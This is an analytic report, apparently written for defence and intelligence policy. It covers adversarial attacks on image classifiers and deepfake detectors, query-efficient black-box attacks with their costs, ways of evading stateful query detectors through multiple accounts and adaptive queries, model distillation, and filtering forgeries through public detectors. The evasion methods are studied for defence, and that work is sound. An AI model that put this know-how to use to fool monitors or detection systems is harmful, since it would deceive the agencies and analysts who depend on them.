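| Collection | Contents | What a surrogate trained on it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| xView | Labelled satellite images of urban and semi-urban areas | Desert scenes; a category for Jeeps |
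| Cars Overhead with Context | Satellite images of cars in similar areas | The same |
| MSTAR | Radar images of ten types of military vehicle | Experience of finding a vehicle in a wide scene |
| MSTAR in Context | The MSTAR vehicles stitched onto larger radar backgrounds | Real scenes with the vehicles in place |

MSTAR is the most obviously military of these. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory published it in 1995, and classifiers trained on it have named the vehicle correctly more than 99 percent of the time. That figure overstates their ability, because every picture is cropped with the vehicle in the centre. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and name the vehicles in larger scenes, and it scored 57 out of 100 on the usual combined measure. When they wrote in 2022, few public radar collections showed targets in their surroundings. Researchers had already fooled MSTAR classifiers,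 but only by changing the image files.

Even if an agency used one of these collections, it may have added a million images of its own, so a model trained only on the public images may be a poor surrogate for the agency's. The RAND team's model, trained on xView, often mistook a Jeep for a building in drone footage of a desert.

The deceiver owns the equipment he wants to hide, which gives him an advantage that no dataset can. He can photograph his own launchers from every angle, in all weathers and under every camouflage net he has, while the agency may have only a few dozen pictures of them. He can also buy commercial satellite images of his own bases. But he can't easily reproduce the agency's sensor or the way the agency prepares its images.

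### When secrecy about data helps

Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to protect its models' weights and training data first. But in a note they call the advantage their attackers gained from leaked details "minor", and suggest weighing the burden of protecting such details against the harm it prevents. Both positions are reasonable, because secrecy causes little trouble for some datasets and a lot for others. Classifying ordinary satellite photographs of airfields, for example, makes them harder for an agency's own contractors to use, while an attacker can still buy similar ones.

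For common objects and ordinary cameras, keeping the training data secret probably does little to stop an attack. If adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, any large collection of aircraft photographs will contain many of the same patterns. Secrecy does more to keep the attacker from knowing how likely he is to succeed. The results of Richards and colleagues suggest that attacks are less predictable when the attacker can't tell which categories his model shares with the target, and a commander may call off a deception that he can't rely on even if it would have worked.

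When Alecci and colleagues gave one category only a fifth of the training pictures, they could easily make the target mistake its members for the common category by slightly changing the picture, whatever the balance in the surrogate's data. Passing off a common item as a rare one was very difficult. If this holds for launchers, a rare launcher is easy to hide with a computed pattern and hard to fake with one. Their evidence comes from telling men from women, though, and real imbalances are far greater than one in five. Still, an opponent who saw how many pictures of each vehicle an agency holds could work out which of his vehicles are easiest to hide, so agencies have good reason to keep such counts secret.

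Keeping training data secret probably helps most when the data come from unusual sensors. A radar image records how a surface reflects radio waves, which ordinary photographs don't show, so a surrogate trained on photographs may rely on quite different patterns from a model trained on radar images. Tramèr and colleagues had to alter their digit images to get this kind of protection, but a secret sensor might provide it without altering the data. The protection would be weaker against an opponent with a similar sensor, such as a state with its own radar satellites.

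Knowledge of the data can also help an attacker who trains no surrogate. The xView model mistook the RAND team's Jeep for a building without any computed pattern, because the model had not been trained on desert scenes or Jeeps. An opponent who discovers that an agency's training pictures contain no snow could move his launchers to snow-covered ground. He would be relying on the agency not having noticed the gap, and the move would fail if the agency sent difficult pictures to an analyst.

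## Do limits on queries stop an attacker from practising?

In a query-based attack, a deceiver uses the target's answers to improve the deception step by step. If he instead trains his own surrogate model, he learns nothing from the target until he uses the deception. Companies that sell access to models limit how many queries a customer may send, and researchers have built software to detect suspicious series of queries. These measures can make an attack on the model they protect slower and more expensive, but they do much less to prevent rehearsal, because a deceiver who faces a classified system rehearses on a different model.

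### Measuring a gradient from answers

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient in a single pass through the model. Without them, he can estimate it by finite differences. He raises one pixel value slightly and records the model's score, then lowers the same value slightly and records the score again. If the score for "aircraft" is 0.9000 with the value raised and 0.9004 with it lowered, raising that value slightly reduces the score. Subtracting the second score from the first and dividing by the difference between the two pixel values gives one entry of the gradient.

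An attacker who estimates a gradient by finite differences needs two queries for every pixel value, according to *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it takes 301,056 queries. Testing each value once and comparing the score with that of the unaltered picture would roughly halve the count, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes using two queries per value as generally more accurate. Even with one query per value, *Prior Convictions* (2018) gives a figure of 268,204 queries for one gradient on a standard classifier that takes larger pictures.

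Each step of an attack needs a new gradient, and the attacks on GPT, Gemini and Claude usually took 300 steps. Measuring that many gradients this way would take about 90 million queries. Google's image-labelling service charged $1.50 per thousand queries and let each user send 1,800 a minute, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). At those rates, altering a single picture would have cost about $135,000 and taken about five weeks.

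### Fewer queries

Attackers can manage with far fewer queries, because a rough gradient is usually enough. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that measures and adjusts only a random selection of pixel values at a time. *Prior Convictions* reports that getting a fifth of the gradient's entries right made a classifier misread more than 60 percent of images.

Changing all the pixels at once saves more. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the picture and notes how the score changes. If x is the picture, u the pattern, μ its strength and f the model's score, the slope in the direction of the pattern is approximately

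[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

If the slope is negative, the pattern lowers the score, so the attacker moves the picture that way; otherwise he moves it the opposite way. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) presents this estimate as the standard one in the field. For a picture of 150,528 values, averaging over a hundred patterns gives a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.026, but that is roughly ten times better than a random guess. The attacker can take thousands of these rough steps with the same number of queries as one exact step.

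Random search doesn't need a gradient. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if the score moves in the right direction, and otherwise discards it. The Square attack does this with randomly placed squares that shrink as the search continues.

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the picture usually leaves that label unchanged. The Boundary attack therefore starts from a picture that the model already labels as the attacker wants, say an empty runway, and moves it in small steps towards the picture he wants mislabelled, keeping a step only if the label stays the same. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) gets a number from the labels by measuring how far the picture can move in a given direction before its label changes. The attacker can then look for the direction with the shortest distance.

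The table gives average query counts on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. Chen and colleagues ran the label-only NES and Boundary attacks. The other four counts come from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) and include about 50 queries used to check for a detector.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Aim | Average queries |
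|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version (random patterns) | Label | Chosen label | 325,200 |
| Boundary | Label | Chosen label | 14,720 |
| HopSkipJump (boundary and gradient) | Label | Chosen label | 1,063 |
| NES | Scores | Chosen label | 861 |
| SurFree (search along the boundary) | Label | Any error | 146 |
| Square | Scores | Any error | 67 |

Hiding the scores made NES need nearly 400 times as many queries, because the attacker had to estimate each score by asking for the labels of some 50 nearby pictures. A later method, HopSkipJump, removed almost all of that increase. The comparison is inexact because the teams did not measure the size of the change to the picture in the same way for every attack. Larger pictures also require more queries. Against a model protected by a detector, HopSkipJump needed an average of 27,620 queries on 224 by 224 pixel pictures and succeeded only half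 the time.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using a surrogate model. Under the strict standard, 18 percent of the photographs that Wang and colleagues altered using open models fooled GPT-5.4. An attacker who doesn't need a particular picture to work could submit each one once and keep those that succeed, which would take five or six queries per success on average. Starting a query-based attack from the surrogate's picture rather than the original might also make some of the failed pictures work.

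### Labels, noise and detectors

A provider can make each answer less informative by returning only a label or by adding a little randomness to the scores, as the paper on output randomization proposed. If each score randomly varies by 0.01, an attacker cannot detect a difference of 0.0004 between two scores without averaging many answers, which takes more queries. Rate limits are a weaker obstacle. At 1,800 queries a minute, the 14,720 queries of the Boundary attack would take about eight minutes and cost about $22.

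Chen and colleagues instead looked for attacks in the pattern of a customer's queries. To measure a gradient, an attacker must send many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. Their detector stores each customer's recent queries and compares every new picture with the 50 most similar ones. If the average difference is too small, the provider closes the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures. The unmodified Boundary attack set off the detector 288 times before finishing one adversarial example, and label-only NES set it off 6,377 times.

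The team then tried to evade its own detector by disguising the queries. Its best method passed each picture through a small neural network that changed the picture's appearance but usually kept its label. This attack succeeded 76 percent of the time but still caused 97 detections. If the provider stores each customer's last 10,000 queries, an attacker would have to add random pictures until the series reached about 970,000 queries to avoid all 97. Chen and colleagues estimated that one adversarial example would cost $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector.

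This estimate assumes the attacker sticks to one account. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker could run the standard attacks against this detector with between 2 and 21 accounts. Later detectors, such as Blacklight, compare each query with everyone's queries and reject the suspicious ones. Blacklight stopped every standard attack Feng's team tried. But an attacker can learn from each rejection how different a query must be to pass, and the team's adaptive attacks used this to get queries accepted. Against each of the four detectors, at least one adaptive attack succeeded almost every time, and the extra queries cost no more than about $18 per picture.

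When the team made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, the detector rejected 0.9 percent of ordinary pictures instead of 0.2 percent, yet every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) treats this trade-off as a general constraint and derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch. Detectors rarely stop an attacker, but they do slow him down, because avoiding detection means sending queries that differ more from each other, which give a poorer estimate of the gradient.

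False alarms would be a particular nuisance in surveillance work. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that stills from a security camera can set off detectors of this type because the images are so alike, and the same should be true of drone video. The paper also discusses flagging accounts that send many pictures on which the model's two best guesses are nearly tied. But by the time an attacker is sending such pictures, he is probably close to success.

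### Which model the limit protects

An outsider cannot query a model on a secret network, but he can query its public counterpart. If that is a commercial product, the provider's limits, prices and detectors apply to him. If it is an open-weight model, he can run it on his own computer, where nobody counts or records his queries. He can also compute gradients directly from the weights instead of estimating them from the model's answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect work done offline and that it fails if the attacker obtains the model.

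Even with a commercial product, query limits restrict only some kinds of rehearsal. They make it hard to compute a pattern from the product's answers, which takes many queries, but a deceiver can test forty finished camouflage nets with about forty. The detector that Chen and colleagues built would miss those tests, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything.

They also point out that an attacker who will accept any mistake can submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Their classifier was right 92 percent of the time, so this would take about 13 pictures on average. A deceiver can do the same with photographs of his own launchers, and 13 dissimilar photographs look like normal use.

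Query limits on the public product still have some value to an agency. They make the deceiver rely more on open surrogates. Many of the pictures he develops on those will fail on the commercial model, and checking each one there costs him money and leaves a trace. Unlimited queries would also help him less than they seem to, because a picture refined over thousands of queries on one version of a product may exploit quirks that the agency's version doesn't share.

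### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can train a copy of a commercial model on its answers, then practise on the copy. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), researchers used commercial services to translate English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia into German, and trained their own translation model on the results. They then looked for small changes to a sentence that made their copy mistranslate it, and tried the same changes on the real services.

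Some of the errors transferred. Google correctly translated a plea for help that mentioned a temperature of over 100°F. When the researchers changed the figure to 102°F, about 39°C, the German translation gave it as over 22°C, which is room temperature. In April 2020 all the attacks they reported still worked on the live services. An agency that reads foreign documents in machine translation could miss such an error, since the translation reads fluently and the analyst may not know the original language.

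A detector that looks for similar queries probably wouldn't catch such copying, because the sentences an imitator submits can be as varied as those in an encyclopedia. The 2020 paper proposed a different defence, in which the service sometimes returns an alternative translation that misdirects the copy's training. This made the copy worse and fewer errors transferred, but it also made the service's own translations slightly worse and slower.

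Since then, distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has become the subject of an international dispute. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms used "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article adds that many people also accuse the American developers of taking training data without permission. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

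Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the American broadcaster WDEZ reported. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. models and judged that the Chinese government probably knew (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not illegal in itself, and it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

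These campaigns were about building better products, and the accusations do not mention rehearsal. But a company that can collect millions of answers could also train a surrogate to rehearse against. A deceiver would need a much narrower copy than a rival chatbot, perhaps one that only judges whether a document looks genuine. He would also want the copy to repeat the original's mistakes, which a competitor would rather avoid.

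It is unclear how many mistakes a distilled model inherits from the original. The translation study shows that some can pass from a service to a copy, but both did the same narrow task. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their models partly on answers from American ones, including Claude and GPT. If chatbots also inherit mistakes, a deceiver might be able to practise on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models without querying the American products or leaving a record with the companies that make them.

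### What a provider's logs could reveal

If a deceiver uses the commercial product, the provider has a record of what he asked, when, and from which account. In the distillation cases, Anthropic used such records to link accounts to one another through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, so logs can sometimes give advance warning.

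Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case, closer to rehearsal, involving a hacking group whose methods matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic could see this because the group used Claude for the work. A forger who asks a chatbot to draft a false order and then judge whether it looks authentic would leave similar evidence.

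Such a forger would be far harder to spot than a distiller. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 queries each, and Anthropic recognised them by their volume and repetition. Forty questions about a letterhead would go unnoticed among the millions that a popular chatbot receives. Even a suspicious series would have innocent explanations, because museum staff, journalists and insurance investigators ask whether documents are genuine, and camouflage manufacturers test their products.

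A provider probably has the best chance of detecting rehearsal when the subject is unusual, because few customers submit the same missile launcher under thirty different covers. An agency that knew which of an opponent's units or documents to look for could describe them to its suppliers, although the description would reveal what the agency was watching. From a match, the agency would learn that someone had tried a deception on the public product, but not whether that person would use it or which version they preferred.

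Intermediaries can hide the customer's identity. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that third-party services that pass queries on to several providers automatically obscure information about the user, and that Chinese companies also use a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare their records. Doing so may still reveal a campaign of millions of queries, but it probably won't reveal a rehearsal that takes only forty.

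When a deceiver runs an open-weight model on his own machines, the supplier has no logs of his queries. An agency that builds on an open model therefore gives up the chance that a supplier will notice someone practising on the public version. Building on a closed product keeps that chance, but only for deceivers who query the product itself. A deceiver who prepares his pictures on free encoders, as the researchers who attacked GPT, Gemini and Claude did, could rehearse without contacting the provider.

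The three agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A provider could do the same to a suspected deceiver, for instance by telling him that a poor forgery looks convincing. He might then use the forgery. But he could use a second account to check the answer, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of deception would also get false answers, perhaps about a document that mattered to him.

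## Do public detectors of synthetic media help forgers?

A forger can test whether a fake photograph looks genuine by downloading a detector of AI-made media and running it at home, instead of asking a chatbot and leaving a record with its provider. He doesn't need to understand how the detector works. He can make many forgeries and keep only the ones it passes as real.

### What a filter can gain

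Suppose a forger makes 1,000 fake photographs and a public detector catches 950 of them. The intelligence agency he wants to fool uses a different detector, which misses 10 percent of his forgeries. How many of the 50 fakes the public detector missed also get past the agency's detector depends on how often the two detectors miss the same fakes.

| Overlap between the two detectors' errors | Chance per survivor | Survivors that pass |
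|---|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 10% | 5 |
| Partial | 50% | 25 |
| Complete | 100% | 50 |

If the agency's detector errs independently of the public one, the forger gains nothing by filtering, because 50 forgeries picked at random would also have a 10 percent chance each of passing. If the two detectors' errors overlap enough that half of the 50 survivors pass, his chance per item is five times higher. If the agency uses the public detector itself, with the same threshold or one that raises fewer false alarms and misses more fakes, all 50 pass.

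Filtering also means that fewer forgeries get caught. If each forgery has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the forger has to send about 50 to get five through, and the agency catches about 45, which is ample warning that someone is forging. If the chance is 50 percent, he sends about ten and the agency catches about five.

A forgery's chance of getting past the agency's detector can't exceed 100 percent, so in this example filtering can multiply it by at most ten. If the detector missed 90 percent of fakes, filtering could multiply the chance by at most 1.1. Filtering therefore matters most when the agency's detector is good. The public detector must also be reasonably good, because a forger who filters with one that can barely tell fakes from real photographs discards forgeries almost at random.

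### Do detectors miss the same fakes?

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tests whether detectors' results are independent of one another, a question on which Ali found no earlier study. Ali works at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, funded the work. The test used 200 images posted on X in the week after OpenAI released its image generator GPT-Image-2 in April 2026, and 200 old photographs from Flickr.

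Hive, a commercial detector, missed 32 of the 200 fakes, and an open detector that Ali calls M-B missed 41. The correlation between the fakes they caught was 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both caught exactly the same ones. These figures imply that about 17 fakes got past both detectors. A forger who tested the fakes on M-B first and kept only the 41 it missed would therefore have got about 17 of them, or 41 percent, past Hive, compared with 16 percent without filtering.

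With only 41 survivors, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. This was also the most similar pair in the study, so a filter made from another detector would probably have helped less. But a correlation of 0.35 helps a forger more than it might seem to. In the example of 1,000 forgeries, about 56 percent of the survivors would get through at that correlation.

M-C, another open detector, caught only 19 of the 200 fakes, so a forger who filtered with it would have kept nearly all of them. Filtering with all three open detectors would have left between 7 and 12 images, four of which also passed Hive. Those numbers are too small to tell whether a stricter filter works better.

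How much detectors' errors overlap probably depends on how closely the detectors are related, as it does for other models. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combined three open detectors, one of them in three versions. Versions with the same architecture differed least in their verdicts, while different architectures made more independent errors. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, a 2026 study of face forgeries, two detectors had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90 separately and 0.94 when the researchers averaged their outputs, so each caught some fakes that the other missed. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

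Detectors can also make the same mistakes as people. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark made entirely of AI images that had fooled human annotators, and almost all off-the-shelf detectors also classified those images as real. This is a problem for an agency that relies on its analysts and its software to catch each other's errors.

For text, the closest thing to a test of filtering is an older experiment with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reports that Grover's developers removed the articles their own detector recognised and found the remaining ones harder to detect. This advantage disappeared when they trained the detector on many of the remaining articles. An agency can use the same remedy by running public detectors on its own fakes and training its private detector on the ones that pass.

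### Altered images and unseen detectors

A forger can also alter a fake until it passes a public detector. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such alterations work on other detectors. The researchers took 4,800 real images and 19,200 AI-generated ones, altered each to mislead seven detectors at once, and released the resulting 216,000 images as a benchmark. The results below are for changes of at most 16 to each pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, the usual limit in the tests on commercial chatbots.

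When the team prepared the images on a single detector, the attack worked mainly on detectors of the same family. Images prepared on a detector built on the CLIP encoder cut the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or less, while two detectors of the older convolutional type stayed at 0.93 or above. But when the team prepared the images on six detectors and tested them on the seventh, the seventh detector's AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, whichever one the team held out.

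Four of the seven had been retrained on the same image collection, though, so the held-out detector was often closely related to the others. Detectors with no part in the attack did better. Among five that other teams had developed, three fell from between 0.70 and 0.89 to between 0.56 and 0.67, and two fell much further, from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. An agency with an independent detector can't know in advance whether its detector would have the smaller or the larger drop.

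These drops overstate what a forger gains, because Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the genuine images to look fake, and a forger cannot alter the genuine photographs that an agency collects. The changes were also often visible, and saving the images as JPEGs weakened the attack, especially against CLIP-based detectors.

The team ran a small test on two commercial services with 50 fakes. Sightengine detected 66 percent of the fakes before the team altered them and none afterwards. Hive detected 60 percent before and 44 percent after, a difference of eight images. The attack on Hive was weak, but Hive had already missed 40 percent of the unaltered fakes, so a forger had less need to alter images to get past it.

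### Detectors on media in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of detectors on real-world material. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages, that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service for journalists. Nine open detectors that had scored AUCs of 0.87 or more in their developers' own tests scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material.

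The performance of NPR, one of the nine detectors, depended heavily on the test images. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that combines text, audio and image detectors, reports that NPR averaged 97 percent accuracy on an academic set of images from several generators. On the images in circulation, its AUC was 0.53.

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors from seven suppliers. The table shows the result for the best detector of each type. The last column is the largest factor by which filtering could multiply a forger's chance of getting past that detector.

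| Medium | Average fall in open detectors' AUC | Best commercial accuracy | Fakes it missed | Most a filter could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | 78% | 23% | 4.3 times |
| Audio | 48% | 89% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| Images | 45% | 82% | 29% | 3.4 times |

The audio result is probably too favourable. When the labelling team could not trace a recording to a source, it labelled the recording fake only if it heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels partly depend on the detectors.

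Chandra and colleagues retrained open detectors on 60 percent of their collection, and the best reached 75 percent accuracy on video and 86 percent on audio, close to the commercial products. They infer that the companies' advantage may come mostly from their training data. If so, a forger with a good collection of recent fakes could build a much better detector for screening his fakes than any he can download. Partly for this reason, the team shares its collection only with verified researchers.

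Detectors also performed poorly in later tests. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found that off-the-shelf detectors correctly classified 49 to 75 percent of images when the fakes came from GPT-Image-2. One of them, B-Free, scored 72 percent on that test but 99 percent when the fakes came from an older generator, Stable Diffusion XL.

Audio detectors have the same trouble with newer fakes. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites a test of eleven academic detectors on social-media recordings in 14 languages. Their equal error rates, at which the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged, were between 40 and 50 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Neural Defend sells a competing product, so it has reason to emphasize such results, but they agree with those of Chandra and colleagues.

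The weakest results are for video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on generated footage of crises, which is close to what a forger might plant on an intelligence agency. The researchers set each detector to flag 5 percent of real videos, a rate at which random flagging would also catch 5 percent of fakes. The detectors caught on average between 6.0 and 7.5 percent of fakes from open generators and between 2.8 and 6.4 percent from closed ones.

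If an agency relied on such a video detector, a forger would have no reason to filter fakes. Filtering would make sense against a good image or audio detector. Commercial products come closest to that standard, and they are also the ones governments buy.

### Which detectors governments use

The U.S. government has paid for public detectors and bought private ones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded the Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme to detect manipulated media. In March 2024 DARPA (2024) announced an open catalogue of the programme's tools and invited companies and universities to build on them. Notebookcheck counted nearly two dozen tools, for photographs, video, text and voice.

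SemaFor ended in September 2024, and DARPA has since been moving its technology into government use, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses*. Some government detectors may therefore be closely related to tools that anyone can download, though DARPA doesn't say which agencies took which tools. An earlier DARPA programme, MediFor, combined many detectors into a single "integrity score" for sorting large volumes of media (GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*). A combined score is harder to fool than one detector, unless the forger can download the detectors and combine them.

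The clearest purchase is from Hive, the company in Ali's test. Hive announced that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had given it a two-year contract to support the intelligence community with video, image and audio detectors that run offline on the customer's own machines. The contract was worth $2.4 million, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*.

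Outsiders can't query Hive's offline version, but they can use its public service. Ali could send it only 100 images a day. That limit would slow a forger with 1,000 forgeries to test, but not one who had first narrowed them to 50 with an open detector. Hive hasn't published how far its offline models differ from those behind the public service.

PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) announced that they had won a challenge run by the Defense Innovation Unit and Japan's defence ministry with a system that includes deepfake detection, but this doesn't show that either government uses the system.

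The public record in Britain and the European Union is mostly about research. GCHQ's cyber centre paid for Ali's study, and the EU's Horizon Europe programme partly funded RAID. Ali's study and RAID both examined the weaknesses of existing detectors, and neither names a detector that a British or European intelligence service uses.

### Should detectors be public?

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, consulted ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work about how widely to share detectors. The dilemma is that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people have access to it. Publishing the trained model helps forgers most, followed by letting anyone query it, then publishing only its design. Admitting only approved users or keeping the detector private helps them least.

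Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger with unlimited queries needs on average 1,000 variations of a fake to beat a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate. This assumes that each variation has an independent chance of evading detection. In practice, a detector that catches one version will often catch the next, so a forger who makes only small changes may need more attempts, unless they use the detector's answers to improve the fake.

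The main argument for openness comes from computer security. *WaveFake* (2021), which presents a collection of fake speech, defends publication with the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that an encryption scheme should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this argument, attackers will eventually adapt to any defence, so keeping research secret mainly hurts the researchers who could improve defences.

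The comparison with encryption is imperfect because Kerckhoffs's principle relies on a secret key to protect messages when the cipher is public. A published detector has no such key, so a forger who has the trained model can check every forgery against it. The closest thing to a key is the detector's weights, which would suggest publishing the method and keeping the trained model private. Leibowicz and colleagues also point out that fraud prevention has often depended on keeping a method secret for a while.

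Keeping detectors secret also makes them harder for outsiders to evaluate and compare. Eddoubi and colleagues could test open detectors on thousands of images but commercial ones on only 50 pairs. Chandra and colleagues' contracts barred them from saying which supplier achieved which score. A government choosing between Hive and Reality Defender, which both took part, can therefore learn from the study how well the best product performed but not which company made it. Singh and colleagues excluded commercial services from their tests because nobody outside the companies can audit them.

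Keeping a detector private also doesn't make it accurate. In a Facebook competition, the team that scored highest on Facebook's own test clips, at about 83 percent, scored only 57 percent on real users' videos, whose makers had not tried to evade detection.

Journalists and human rights groups that can't build their own detectors also need access to them, to expose fakes and to defend genuine recordings dismissed as fake. Leibowicz and colleagues worry that restrictions would leave organisations in poorer countries with little access, and the same must be true of small states without a research agency like DARPA. The researchers suggest giving weaker detectors to many vetted users, with limits on queries, and keeping the best ones for a few trusted organisations and the most serious cases.

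This compromise suits intelligence agencies fairly well, because a public detector harms an agency only to the extent that it makes the same errors as the agency's own detector. Publishing a detector that no agency uses does them little harm and helps journalists a great deal. But if an agency buys a detector that is also on public sale, or builds one from the SemaFor catalogue without retraining it, forgers can better filter out the fakes that the agency would catch. The case against publication is therefore strongest for the agency's own detector and those closely related to it.

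### Checks that don't need a detector

An agency can also check where a file came from. Some software attaches a signed record of this, using a standard called C2PA, and some image generators add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID. A genuine record or watermark can establish that a picture is synthetic even if the picture would fool a detector.

These marks are easy to lose or avoid. X removes the C2PA records from uploaded pictures, so none of Ali's images still had one. OpenAI's checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the 200 fakes and in none of the genuine photographs. The watermark first appeared in images posted on 25 April 2026, and 36 of the 55 images posted from then on had it. But a forger can use a generator that adds no mark, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that an image is genuine. Leibowicz and colleagues recommend watermarks because they would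 stop casual forgers, but concede that they would not stop a state.

Source checks are harder for a forger to filter against. Leibowicz and colleagues list several: finding the original clip used to make the fake, comparing it with footage from another angle, and checking whether the person shown was in the country at the time or whether the sun was in the right place. None of these depends on traces that a generator leaves in the file, so passing every public detector doesn't make a forgery more likely to pass them.

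Chandra and colleagues relied mainly on such checks to label their collection. Their staff searched for original sources, consulted professional fact-checkers and compared clips with full-length recordings. When the team leader rechecked samples, the leader and staff disagreed on whether an item was real or fake in at most 2.1 percent of cases. The staff could label an item "unknown" and leave it out, which an analyst with an urgent report to write often can't do.

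Source checks take people's time, and they are generally harder for intelligence agencies than for fact-checkers. A politician's speech usually has an original somewhere on the internet, but an intercepted call or a stolen memorandum is valuable because nobody else has it. An analyst then has to judge the person or channel that supplied it. A forger can also prepare a false account of where the material came from, but he can't use a detector to test whether that account is convincing.

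## Do rehearsed deceptions work in the physical world?

A forger can give the agency exactly the file he tested, but someone hiding a truck cannot control the picture, because the agency's camera takes it from a height and angle he does not choose. Printing or painting, the weather, the lens and usually image compression also change how his design appears in the image that the agency's software processes. In tests on real vehicles, patterns computed to fool such software have lost much of their effect as a result. Ordinary paint, nets and decoys depend less on fine detail, and a deceiver can rehearse those too.

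### From the printer to the camera

The usual physical attack is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model misread the scene around it. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, so the patch changes when printed. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They then limited their software to the colours their printer could produce. The printable pattern worked better than one made from standard screen colours against three models but worse against several others, and the researchers could not explain why.

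Distance does much more damage. A camera averages everything that falls within one pixel, so fine detail disappears as the camera moves away. If a pattern has R elements across a panel s metres wide, and each pixel covers g metres of ground, then the number of elements in one pixel is

R × g / s

For 256 elements on a panel 2 metres wide, with each pixel covering 5.6 centimetres, this gives 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7. The camera therefore records the whole pattern as a grid about 36 blurred blocks wide. Shrestha and colleagues removed the finest detail from their design in advance because the camera would not have captured it. Even so, the design's success in simulation fell steeply with height. The figures below are for a model whose weights the team had, with the panel viewed from almost directly overhead.

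| Height of the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

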